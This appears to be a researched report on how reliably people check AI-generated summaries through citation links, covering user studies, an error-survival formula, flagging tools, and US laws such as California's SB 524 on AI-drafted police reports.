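An automated checker can narrow the search for errors, but a reviewer still has to open the linked passage and notice the mistake. In experiments, people who look at a relevant passage notice most errors, but when researchers have counted clicks, they have found that most people didn't open the links.

### Errors people notice when they look

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, compared three kinds of material that a reviewer might open. They recruited 162 members of the US public online and had them check facts that a language model had extracted from three articles about threatened animals. For each article, the model had filled in five fields, such as the study's location and main finding.

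All 15 of the model's answers were right, so the researchers prompted it to write a plausible wrong version of each. For an article about the capercaillie, a large grouse, the wrong version gave the location as Alberta, Canada, instead of Scotland. On average, 30% of the answers participants saw were wrong.

The researchers randomly assigned 54 people to each of three groups. The first group could open the full article. The second saw the three paragraphs that shared the most words with the answer and its field. The third read a language model's explanation of the answer.

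| | Full article | Three passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted as right | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Right answers rejected (calculated) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The differences in overall accuracy weren't statistically significant. But overall accuracy is a poor measure here, because a person who accepted every answer without reading anything would have scored 70%.

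The last two rows follow from the two above them. Correct judgements consist of right answers accepted and wrong answers caught. Acceptances consist of right answers accepted and wrong answers missed. If *e* is the share of wrong answers caught, subtracting one from the other gives:

correct − accepted = 0.3e − 0.3(1 − e) = 0.6e − 0.3

For the explanation group, the difference is 0.808 − 0.865 = −0.057, so *e* is about 0.40. Irons and colleagues confirm that this group did significantly worse than the other two on wrong answers. Its members also put more trust in the AI that had extracted the answers, rating it 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for people with the full article.

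The researchers had prompted the model to write explanations that justified each answer, though it sometimes objected to a wrong one anyway. They had also told participants that a different AI would check the answer. The 40% therefore measures the effect of a mostly one-sided defence that readers took for an independent check. A fairer checker would probably do less harm.

An earlier experiment also favours showing people passages. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged factual claims with 59% accuracy unaided and 73% with ten paragraphs from Wikipedia. ChatGPT's explanations cut the time per claim from about two and a half minutes to one, but did not make people significantly more accurate than the paragraphs did.

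People with passages rejected more correct answers than people with the full article. Irons and colleagues suggest that they may have rejected an answer when the three paragraphs didn't settle it. For a reviewer, rejecting a correct claim is safer than accepting a wrong one if the rest of the record is one click away, which it wasn't in the experiment. Passages also seemed to work less well for answers that combined several facts, although the difference from the full article wasn't significant. Many claims in a case summary also combine several facts, so a passage link should open the passage inside the record and not as an isolated quotation.

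The display also affects how many errors people notice. *HoT* (2025) compared how people checked a model's answers with and without highlights on the supporting facts. With highlights, people spent about 25% less time and were better at confirming right answers (84% against 79%), but they were worse at catching wrong ones, judging only 55% of those correctly. Highlights may encourage people to look for agreement. Other layouts can help people find errors. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), people found the exact faulty step in a model's reasoning 85% of the time with an interactive graph, compared with 66% with ordinary text.

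### Trust in citations that nobody opens

Irons and colleagues excluded results from articles where a participant had hardly opened the material, so their figures cover only people who looked at it. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) studied people who were free not to look.

In March 2024, researchers had 303 people recruited online each ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4 wrote the answers, which the researchers cut to three sentences. Software then searched Google for pages that matched each answer and attached none, one or five of them as numbered citations. Some participants instead got random citations taken from other people's questions.

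Trust averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five wasn't significant. GPT-4 wrote each answer before the software added any citations, so the citations raised trust without making the answers more accurate.

Random citations seem to have had about a third of this effect. In the researchers' statistical model, citations raised trust by 0.39 points and making them random lowered it by 0.27, leaving a gain of 0.13. Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations raise trust, but their evidence is thin. They don't report a test directly comparing all the randomly cited answers with the uncited ones. They also treat about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave ten, which makes small differences look more certain than they are.

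People checked the citations on 193 of 1,976 cited answers (just under 10%) by moving the mouse over a number to see a web address. Even fewer people may have read a source. People gave lower ratings to the answers they checked, which could mean either that checking reduces trust or that people check answers they already doubt, as the researchers' theory predicts. The second explanation is more likely, because people's trust in later answers didn't fall after they checked a random citation and saw the address of an irrelevant page.

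SymGen's users likewise felt more confident with links without spotting more errors, whereas Scout's users felt slightly less sure of their work.

### How often people open a reference

Counts of clicks on public websites are very low.

| Setting | What researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia, one month | Page views with a click on a reference | 0.29% |
| Google's AI Overviews, March 2025 | Visits with a click on a cited source | About 1% |
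| Chatbot experiment, March 2024 | Cited answers where the user hovered over a citation | 9.8% |
| Nine AI systems, 12 students | Clicks on references, for the system with the most | About 12% |

The Wikipedia figure comes from Piccardi (2020), *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia*. According to *Navigating Knowledge* (2025), Wikipedia's reference sections contained more than 35 million links, and readers clicked them about 14 million times in a month. Even if every click was on a different link, about 60% of the links went unopened. Readers clicked more often on short, low-quality pages, which suggests that they were usually looking for information the page lacked rather than checking what it said.

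Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, studied the browsing records of 900 US adults. People clicked a source link in an AI Overview, the AI-written summary that Google puts above some search results, on 1% of the pages that had one. This is probably a slight undercount, because the researchers looked only at the first three sources and collected the search pages again in April, when some summaries may have changed. People clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of pages with an AI Overview, compared with 15% of pages without one, and were more likely to stop browsing altogether after a page with one. The researchers can't show that the summaries caused this, but the difference remained after they allowed for the kind of search and each person's habits.

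These rates are weak evidence of what a caseworker would do. Someone who looks up the height of a mountain loses almost nothing by being wrong and has no duty to check. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked the students in the table to judge whether answers were accurate, so those students are a closer comparison. The instructions didn't mention references, and most students judged by whether the answer sounded plausible. But there were only 12 students, and they faced no consequences for missing an error.

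Doctors have much stronger reasons to check, but in a simulation by Biro and colleagues they often let errors through. Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) summarises the study, in which 20 primary care doctors each reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Four of the drafts contained an inaccuracy or a potentially harmful omission. Depending on the error, 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal with it adequately. They sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

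The study shows that doctors can leave most errors uncorrected even when they have a professional duty to check, though it didn't measure how often they open links. Official guidance often depends on that duty. *Regulating the drafting fiction* reviews guidance on AI scribes, which draft medical notes from consultations, and finds that the central safeguard is the clinician's own verification. Under one Australian guide, the clinician is expected to confirm that the information is "true, accurate, and complete".

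Paid reviewers probably open far more than 1% of links. The best direct count still comes from the Norwegian study, in which physicians opened about three links per case.

### The chance that an error survives

Suppose a reviewer opens a share *p* of the links in a summary and notices an error with probability *d* after opening the link beside it. The reviewer catches a given error only if both happen, so the chance that it survives is:

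survival = 1 − pd

With *p* = 0.2 and *d* = 0.8, this is 1 − 0.16 = 0.84, so 84% of errors get through. The value of *d* is close to the 81% for people with passages in Irons and colleagues' experiment, but the value of *p* is high if the Norwegian count is typical. That count would imply a rate of three links out of 37 for Scout, and about 94% of errors would then get through.

If reviewers open 20% of the links and notice 80% of the errors they check, 84% of errors survive. For a summary with three errors, the chance that the reviewer misses all of them is 0.84³, or 59%. Better passages would help only a little, because 80% of errors would survive even if reviewers noticed every error behind the links they opened. Doubling the share of links opened to 40% would reduce survival to 68%.

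The formula assumes that reviewers are no more likely to open a link beside a wrong claim than one beside a right claim. An experienced caseworker may catch more errors than it predicts by noticing that a date looks odd. But language models tend to produce plausible errors, and a reviewer may sensibly choose links by importance, which leaves errors in minor claims unchecked. For an omission, *p* is zero because there is no link to open. Kahl and colleagues warn that missing information is harder to detect than invented information, and suggest treating AI summaries as a starting point when time is short, not as a replacement for reviewing the chart.

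The share of links opened also depends on how many there are. At 33 seconds per judgement, a reviewer with four and a half minutes can check about eight claims. That is 80% of the claims in a ten-claim summary, where 36% of errors go undetected, but only 20% in a 40-claim summary, where 84% go undetected. Adding a second link to each of the 40 claims would reduce the share of links opened to 10%. If only one of the two links reveals the error and the reviewer can't tell which, 92% of errors go undetected.

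When time is fixed, people therefore open a smaller share of the links as the number of links grows. It's less clear that they open fewer in total. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, 59 of the 101 people who saw five citations per answer checked at least once, compared with 24 of the 96 who saw one. A longer list may have been more noticeable, or just easier to touch with the mouse. The proportion of people who checked was 2.3 times as high with five times as many links, so the share of links checked could still have fallen.

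### Sending reviewers to the doubtful claims

Flags change the calculation because the reviewer no longer spreads a few openings across the whole summary. Suppose the automated checker flags a share *r* of the errors, and the reviewer opens a share *f* of the flagged claims and *u* of the others. The chance that an error survives becomes:

survival = 1 − d × (r × f + (1 − r) × u)

The table keeps *d* at 0.8 and assumes that reviewers with flags open only 5% of the unflagged claims.

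| Situation | Errors that survive |
|---|---|
| No flags, reviewer opens 20% of links | 84% |
| Checker flags 80% of errors, reviewer opens 90% of flags | 42% |
| Checker flags 39% of errors, reviewer opens 90% of flags | 69% |
| Checker flags 80% of errors, reviewer opens 30% of flags | 80% |

Flags can halve the number of remaining errors without giving the reviewer more work. If the checker flags six claims out of 40, the reviewer in the second row opens about seven links, compared with eight in the first. Even a poor checker helps. The 39% in the third row is the pessimistic estimate for GANDR's Critic in ordinary use.

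Nearly all the benefit disappears in the last row, where reviewers no longer take the flags seriously. This could happen with a checker like Duke's, which was wrong about 11 of its 17 flags. Flags also make reviewers less likely to catch errors the checker missed. When reviewers open only 5% of unflagged claims, such an error has a 96% chance of surviving, compared with 84% without flags. The random checks of accepted claims suggested in the previous section would also reduce that risk.

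These are calculations, and experiments with real displays have had more mixed results. Xu and colleagues built a display that colours each summary sentence according to the language model's verdicts on its claims. A sentence with one good claim and one bad one appears in two colours, so the reviewer can see that it needs attention before opening anything. Clicking a claim shows the reason for the verdict and highlights the relevant sentences in the source documents.

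In their test, 18 people each completed ten tasks with each of three layouts, using sets of 60 news articles. When the display arranged the articles by their relevance to the summary, people scored an average of 8.61 out of 10 and took 8.24 minutes. With the same articles in a plain list, they scored 6.33 and took 12.25 minutes.

The people with the plain list also had the coloured verdicts, so the test measured the benefit of arranging the documents, not of flagging doubtful claims. The arrangement helped most with tasks such as identifying the topics that the articles covered. It didn't significantly improve people's ability to find the unsupported claim, and when they had to pick out the documents behind a sentence, it made them more confident but no more accurate.

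Another layout, the map of documents and summary sentences described earlier, may be more useful for finding omissions. In a demonstration with 60 articles, all the summary sentences appeared near the business articles, leaving a cluster of 26 science articles with none nearby.

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing flags. In the study, 26 NASA researchers each edited two AI-written drafts of about 300 words about papers on exploring Mars. For one draft, they had a chatbot whose answers linked to the exact source text. For the other, the display also marked claims in its answers that the papers didn't support and claims in the papers that the answers had left out.

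The marks lowered trust in the AI from 4.22 to 3.68 out of 7 but did not significantly change how much people edited. The finished texts were 73% similar to the drafts when participants had ordinary links and 75% similar when they had the marks. More than half the participants mentioned lack of time, since the researchers had suggested about 20 minutes per task and the software was slow. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". Participants also found the display cluttered.

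The researchers counted changed words, not corrected errors, so this result doesn't prove that flags fail. A participant who replaced one wrong number would have fixed a serious mistake while leaving the draft almost identical. Still, the result is a reason not to measure trust alone, because participants became more suspicious but didn't measurably change how much they edited. The researchers also excluded 12 people who finished the study, some of them for rushing through without using the display, so ordinary users may pay even less attention to the marks.

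### Real oversight or a licence to trust

The case that links give reviewers real oversight depends mainly on what happens after they click. People given source passages caught about four in five errors, and did so faster than people given the whole article. Martin-Boyle and colleagues also cite a finding by Kim and colleagues that sources made people less likely to rely on wrong answers, while explanations made them more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Without a link, a reviewer under time pressure will often let a doubtful claim pass.

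The opposing view is that links mainly encourage people to trust a summary without checking it. Ding and colleagues' participants trusted cited answers more and left 90% of them unchecked. An organisation can make the same mistake on a larger scale. If the Home Office added passage links to its interview summaries, it could truthfully call every claim checkable even if caseworkers had checked almost none.

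Both views can be right, because the first is about *d* and the second is about *p*. Which matters more depends on what reviewers would have done without the links. Suppose a doctor facing a thousand-page chart would have looked up only 5% of the claims. The doctor would miss 96% of the errors without links and 84% with them, so the links help. Now suppose a caseworker would have read a whole interview transcript and caught 74% of the errors, like the people with the full article. If the caseworker opened 20% of the links instead, the share of errors missed would rise from 26% to 84%, more than three times as many.

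The articles in that experiment were much shorter than an asylum transcript, so 74% is probably too high for the caseworker. But the comparison suggests that the benefit of links is clearest when nobody would otherwise read the whole record. Links could do harm when reading the whole record is possible and required, because they could make a partial check feel sufficient.

### Planted errors and logged openings

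The test proposed for Scout, which plants errors in drafts and compares reviewers with and without working links, would do much to settle this. A third group should get reference numbers that look the same but open nothing. If links help reviewers check summaries, the group with working links will catch more errors than the group with no references. If references mainly make reviewers more trusting, the group whose numbers open nothing will catch the fewest errors, and working links will help little or not at all. A fourth group, with the full record and no summary, would show what reviewers can achieve by reading everything.

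The software should log every link a reviewer opens and how long the source passage stays on the screen. If a reviewer misses a planted error, the log shows whether they opened the link. The remedy is fewer links or better flags if they never opened it, and a clearer display if they opened it but still missed the error.

The participants should be professionals who do this work, with their usual caseload and deadlines, since time pressure seems to have overridden the NASA researchers' doubts. With fifty reviewers in each group and four planted errors per reviewer, each group would have 200 chances to catch an error. If the true survival rate were 84%, the margin of error would be about five percentage points, or somewhat more because results from the same person tend to be similar. That is precise enough to distinguish 84% from the 69% that even a poor checker might achieve.

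A hospital or government office could start logging which links staff open with its next software update, without waiting for an experiment. It should be careful about setting a target for the number of links opened, because staff can meet that target by clicking without reading, whereas they have to read the passage to catch a planted error.

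## Laws that require a trail back to the record

Some American laws require people to keep the sources behind a document or show them to others. California's SB 524 covers police reports drafted with AI, Federal Rule of Evidence 1006 covers summaries of bulky evidence in court, and a clause in the federal medical device law covers software that advises clinicians. Only SB 524 is specifically about AI, and none of them requires links to individual passages in the sources.

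### Police reports that start as a transcript

Axon, which makes Tasers, introduced Draft One in 2024. A police officer selects one or more body camera recordings, and a language model turns the audio transcript into a narrative of up to 800 words, without using the video images. The officer can also type or dictate extra details to add. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) tells officers to check the draft, fill in the bracketed gaps and sign an acknowledgement before they submit it.

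The finished report can influence whether prosecutors charge a suspect and whether a judge keeps that person in jail. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, asks what happens if a suspect says "yeah" throughout a conversation just to show that he is listening. The model might write that he agreed with the officer, or even confessed.

When EFF published an investigation of Draft One in July 2025, the tool didn't save its drafts. Once an officer had pasted the text into another system and closed the browser tab, only the edited report was left, so nobody could check whether the model or the officer had written a given sentence.

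Axon deliberately designed Draft One not to keep its drafts. A product manager explained to a police audience that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches". *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used* (Belanger, 2025) quotes a fuller defence from the company, which said that police have long saved only the final, approved report and that Draft One followed that practice. Another Axon manager said that nobody expects an officer with a word processor to save every draft.

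EFF replies that a word-processed report has one author, while a Draft One report has two. This seems right. A defence lawyer can ask an officer about a sentence the officer deleted, but can't question a language model, so the draft is the only evidence of what the model contributed. Without the draft, a police chief also can't find out whether officers correct the model's text or just sign it.

Axon logged each use of Draft One, but some departments couldn't use the logs to list the reports written with it. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they had no way to search for these reports. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, required a disclosure in each one, so it could search for the words "Draft One" and found more than 3,000 reports from about four months.

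### What SB 524 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 524 on 10 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 as section 13663 of the state's Penal Code. AGORA's *California SB 524*, an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the text. Each police agency must have a policy that requires two things of an official report drafted with AI:

- The report names every AI program used and states, "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence."
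- The officer signs to verify that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true and correct.

For as long as the agency keeps the official report, it must also keep the first draft and an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and which video and audio footage, if any, was used to write the report.

Axon's default acknowledgement is weaker than the signature the law describes. The officer confirms that the report is "an accurate representation of my recollection", which could be true even if the report's facts are wrong. The acknowledgement names Draft One but doesn't include the required sentence about AI. Agencies can easily fix this by rewriting the acknowledgement and adding a header or footer, but a California agency that kept the defaults would not comply with the law.

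The same is true of the first draft. Axon gives December 2025 as the release date of a feature that keeps the original draft. It is off until an administrator turns it on. A second setting deletes each draft when the agency deletes the recordings it was based on. Axon warns agencies not to use this setting if they must keep reports longer than recordings.

### Where the police trail stops

Suppose a report includes the sentence "He agreed that he had hit the man," and the defence suspects it came from a "yeah". The first draft shows whether the sentence was there before the officer edited it. The audit trail gives the ID of the recording, but the law doesn't require a time or a line of the transcript, so somebody has to search the whole recording for the word. The officer can see the transcript beside the draft while editing, but Axon's guide describes no link between a sentence and the words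 behind it.

The sentence may also have come from the officer. If the officer typed "admitted hitting him" into the box for extra details, the model would have worked that into the draft. Draft One logs whether the officer added details but doesn't store them. The first draft therefore proves that the software produced the sentence, but not whether its content came from the recording or the officer. An agency can also let officers generate a draft from typed or spoken notes, without a recording.

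SB 524 requires the agency to keep a note of which footage it used, but not to keep the footage. Another section of the Penal Code advises agencies to keep ordinary body camera footage for at least 60 days and footage of an arrest for at least two years. An agency might keep the report much longer than the footage, and the audit trail would then contain the ID of a recording that no longer exists.

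Legislators also removed a useful requirement from the bill. The version in the July 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 524* (2025), would have required a record of who changed a report. The final law doesn't, so if a supervisor rewrites a sentence after the officer's edits, the audit trail needn't show it.

SB 524 doesn't give anyone a right to see the draft or the audit trail. Defendants have to rely on the ordinary rules about what prosecutors must hand over, though they at least know from the disclosure that there is a draft to ask for. Under the law, a draft is also not an officer's statement. This is fair to an officer who corrected the model's mistake, but it probably makes it harder for the defence to argue that the officer changed their story when the report differs from the draft.

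The text names no penalty for an agency that loses the trail, and doesn't bar a report that lacks one from court. A judge might still give the report less weight, as two cases in Arizona show. ABC15's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* describes them. In November 2026 a court commissioner in Maricopa County, Daniel Fenzel, released a man or woman arrested for drunk driving because he couldn't find probable cause. The trooper had used a tool called Truleo, and a note on the report stated that everything in it was based solely on the officer's account. That original account wasn't attached, so Fenzel couldn't tell which observations the AI had written. In the second case he found probable cause for two lesser charges but gave the evidence limited weight, again because he didn't know how much the AI had contributed. (He rejected the most serious charge for an ordinary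 lack of evidence.)

Fenzel may be unusual, since the police department in the second case knows of no other commissioner in the county who has made such findings. But his reasoning shows the limits of disclosure, because both reports disclosed the use of AI. Two days before the arrest in the second case, the county's prosecutors had sent police agencies a draft of a longer notice, in which the officer declares that AI helped only with grammar, organisation, formatting and clarity. A judge can't check that declaration either without the draft of the report or the officer's notes. The first draft kept under California's SB 524 would help, but Fenzel wanted to see the officer's own account, which the law doesn't require anyone to keep.

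### Summaries of evidence in federal court

In US federal courts, a party normally has to produce the original document to prove what it contains. Federal Rule of Evidence 1006, in force since 1975, allows a summary instead when the volume of material is too large to examine conveniently in court. For example, a lawyer trying to prove the total unpaid rent on a landlord's 2,000 flats could offer a table of totals rather than read 2,000 ledgers to a jury.

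In return, the lawyer must make the originals or duplicates available to the other parties to examine or copy at a reasonable time and place. The judge can also order the lawyer to bring these records to court. An amendment in force since 1 December 2024 makes clear that the summary itself is evidence, whether or not the underlying records are also in evidence. Those records must still be admissible, so a party can't get an inadmissible letter into evidence by summarising it.

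The rule relies on an opponent to do the checking. The tenants' lawyer has a reason to look for mistakes and receives all the ledgers, including any that the table leaves out. Of the three laws, this one protects best against omissions. In the original dispute, Mr Harker would have noticed at once that his denial was missing. Asylum claimants can't catch such omissions because they can't see the summaries of their interviews.

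It also relies on a person to explain the summary. In *United States v. Bray* (1998), a federal appeals court required the summary to be accurate and said that the person who supervised its preparation should introduce it. An accountant can explain why she left out a disputed payment, but an assistant who gave the ledgers to a language model can describe the prompt and the files without being able to explain why the model left something out. Police officers face the same problem with AI-written reports. Eric Atstupenas, a lawyer for police chiefs in Massachusetts, reminds them that "the software does not testify" (*AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?*, Police1, 2026).

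Rule 1006 doesn't require a reference beside each figure. In *Air Safety v. Roman Catholic Archbishop of Boston* (1996), another appeals court asked for a list or description of the supporting documents, stating when and where the other side could see them. That standard is sensible for boxes of invoices but weak for an AI summary of two million emails. The other side would have to search for the passage behind each claim, even though the side that produced the summary could have had software record it.

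The rule sets no retention period, but a party that wants to use the summary has to keep the originals long enough to share them. If it doesn't make them available, the judge can refuse to admit the summary. Unlike SB 524, the rule makes the party that could have kept the trail bear the consequences when it is missing.

### Clinical software and the basis for a recommendation

The 21st Century Cures Act, which Congress passed in December 2016, excludes some clinical software from the legal definition of a medical device, so its maker can sell it without seeking clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). One condition is that the software is meant to let a health professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on them. Another restricts the software's inputs. A program that analyses a scan or a heart signal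 doesn't qualify, even if a professional can fully review the basis for its recommendations.

The word "basis" covers more than the patient's record. The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026, asks makers to describe in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, what data they used to develop it and how well it performed in tests. The output should also show the relevant facts about the patient and any unknowns, such as missing or unexpected data.

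Links to the record help reviewers check facts about the patient. Suppose software recommends that the kidney specialist stop her patient's spironolactone because potassium has risen to 5.6. A passage link opens the lab result, so she can confirm the number, the date and the patient. To review the basis for the recommendation, she also needs two things that a link to the record can't provide: the guideline that sets the threshold and an explanation of why the software applied it to this patient.

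The request to show missing data is useful for summaries. If a tool searches only the last two years of a chart, as Duke's now does, a notice of this limit would let the specialist know that an older drug reaction might not appear.

A tool that only summarises may not need to pass this test, because "potassium rose from 4.4 to 5.6" is a fact, not a recommendation. But the distinction is slight, because a summary that places the rise directly after the start of the drug already suggests what to do about it.

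The right to review belongs to the professional. The exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients directly, and it gives patients no access. The law also sets no retention period, because it covers only the moment of decision. Under the FDA's guidance, software for urgent, critical decisions fails the test because the professional would have no time to review anything. A clinician with six minutes to check 37 claims is in a similar position, but the test depends on the maker's intended use for the software and doesn't require evidence that users open the links.

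If the software doesn't allow independent review, the FDA can regulate it as a device. The makers of many products would then need clearance before selling them. This consequence falls on the product as a whole, so the clause gives no remedy to a doctor who finds one broken link.

### Whether a decorative citation would be enough

| | SB 524 | Rule 1006 | Independent-review criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
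| Who may follow the trail | Not specified | The other parties and the judge | The health professional |
| How fine it must be | The recording | The documents | Enough to review the recommendation |
| How long to keep it | As long as the report, but this doesn't cover the footage | Long enough for the other side to examine the originals | Not specified |
| If it is missing | No stated penalty | The judge can exclude the summary | The FDA can regulate the software as a device |
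| Would a decorative citation meet the wording? | Yes | Yes, if the originals are available | No |

SB 524 doesn't require references in a report's text, so it doesn't require them to be right. A report would still comply if an AI tool put an invented time such as "video, 14:32" after every sentence. The audit trail is safer in Draft One because the software logs the recording IDs, so the language model can't invent them.

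Invented references wouldn't violate the procedure in Rule 1006 as long as the other side received the originals. But they would be risky, because an opponent who looked for "record 7" and found only three records would use that to attack the whole summary.

The clinical software clause has the strictest wording. A doctor can't review the basis for a recommendation if the guideline it cites doesn't exist. In practice, a maker can decide that its product qualifies without asking the FDA first, so citations that don't support the recommendations could remain in use until a customer or the FDA looked them up.

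California has since addressed such citations directly in SB 574, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Arnold & Porter's *California's New AI Law* (2026), the law forbids court filings with any citation that a responsible attorney "has not personally verified", whether or not AI supplied it. The rule is part of the state's sanctions law, and firms will usually share responsibility for their lawyers' violations. A similar rule in SB 524 could have required officers to check any recording time cited in a report. That rule would not have covered sentences without citations, so SB 524 would also have needed to require citations for important sentences.

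### Cost, storage and privacy

Police organisations opposed SB 524 partly because of its cost. The Peace Officers Research Association of California (PORAC), which lobbies for police unions, told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that the bill would take officers away from their main duties and add training and storage costs. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 524* (2025) gives a modest estimate, a total that could exceed $150,000 for about 600 agencies, or $250 each. That figure is a minimum, and an agency that uses AI every day will pay more than one that only has to adopt a policy.

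The bill's sponsor, the California Public Defenders Association, replied that Draft One could already do everything required and that agencies would only have to adjust its settings. The association was wrong about the first draft, which Axon wasn't saving at the time. But Axon announced a way to save it within months of the signing, which suggests that the obstacle wasn't very large. *New state law requires additional safeguards when police use generative AI* (KVPR, 2025) reports that police in Fresno didn't expect the rules to be especially burdensome. Police interest in the tools has also continued since the law passed. San Diego's police barred staff in December 2025 from using unapproved AI for reports, but *San Diego Police Department Is Weighing Using AI to Write Police Reports* (McWhinney, 2026) reports that the department asked for information about AI report-writing programs the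 following July.

Storing the drafts should cost almost nothing. An 800-word draft takes up about five kilobytes, so a million would fit in five gigabytes, about as much as a few hours of video. Footage is more expensive to store, and SB 524 leaves its retention to other rules. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the transcript and the few minutes of audio behind the important claims and delete the rest, but someone would first have to link those claims to the audio. PORAC objected most strongly to an early version that required agencies to keep every draft, and legislators dropped that requirement.

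Under Rule 1006, the other side has to pay to check the summary. A large company can hire accountants to go through 2,000 ledgers, while a defendant with a public defender may only be able to check a sample. Passage links would narrow that gap, and the party offering an AI summary could provide them at little extra cost if its software saved them from the start.

Privacy is the strongest objection, because a trail keeps more personal information in more places. A first draft can contain a victim's address that the officer later removed. In court, the originals behind a summary may include the bank details of people unconnected to the case. Judges can limit who sees such records and what they do with them, so the usual answer is to restrict access but keep the trail.

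Restricting access to drafts can conflict with the requirement to keep them. When an agency redacts a narrative to seal part of an incident, Axon's records system deletes the original draft completely unless somebody has downloaded it first. That protects the person whose details are under seal, but if the agency keeps the rest of the report, SB 524 still requires it to keep the draft. Keeping a redacted copy of the draft and restricting access to the full version would better meet both aims.

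The companies that process the recordings pose another risk. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection worried that body camera data could be used to train other products, such as facial recognition, although it had no evidence that this was happening. SB 524 forbids vendors from selling or sharing the information except for the agency's purposes or under a court order. But it also lets them access the data for "system refinement", a broad phrase that an agency should define in the contract.

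PORAC also feared that the disclosure would make a report look unreliable even if the officer had checked every word. The Arizona cases suggest this can happen. But Fenzel objected to not knowing what the AI had written, and an officer can answer that objection by producing the first draft, the recording and their own notes. Keeping first drafts therefore most benefits the officers who correct them carefully.
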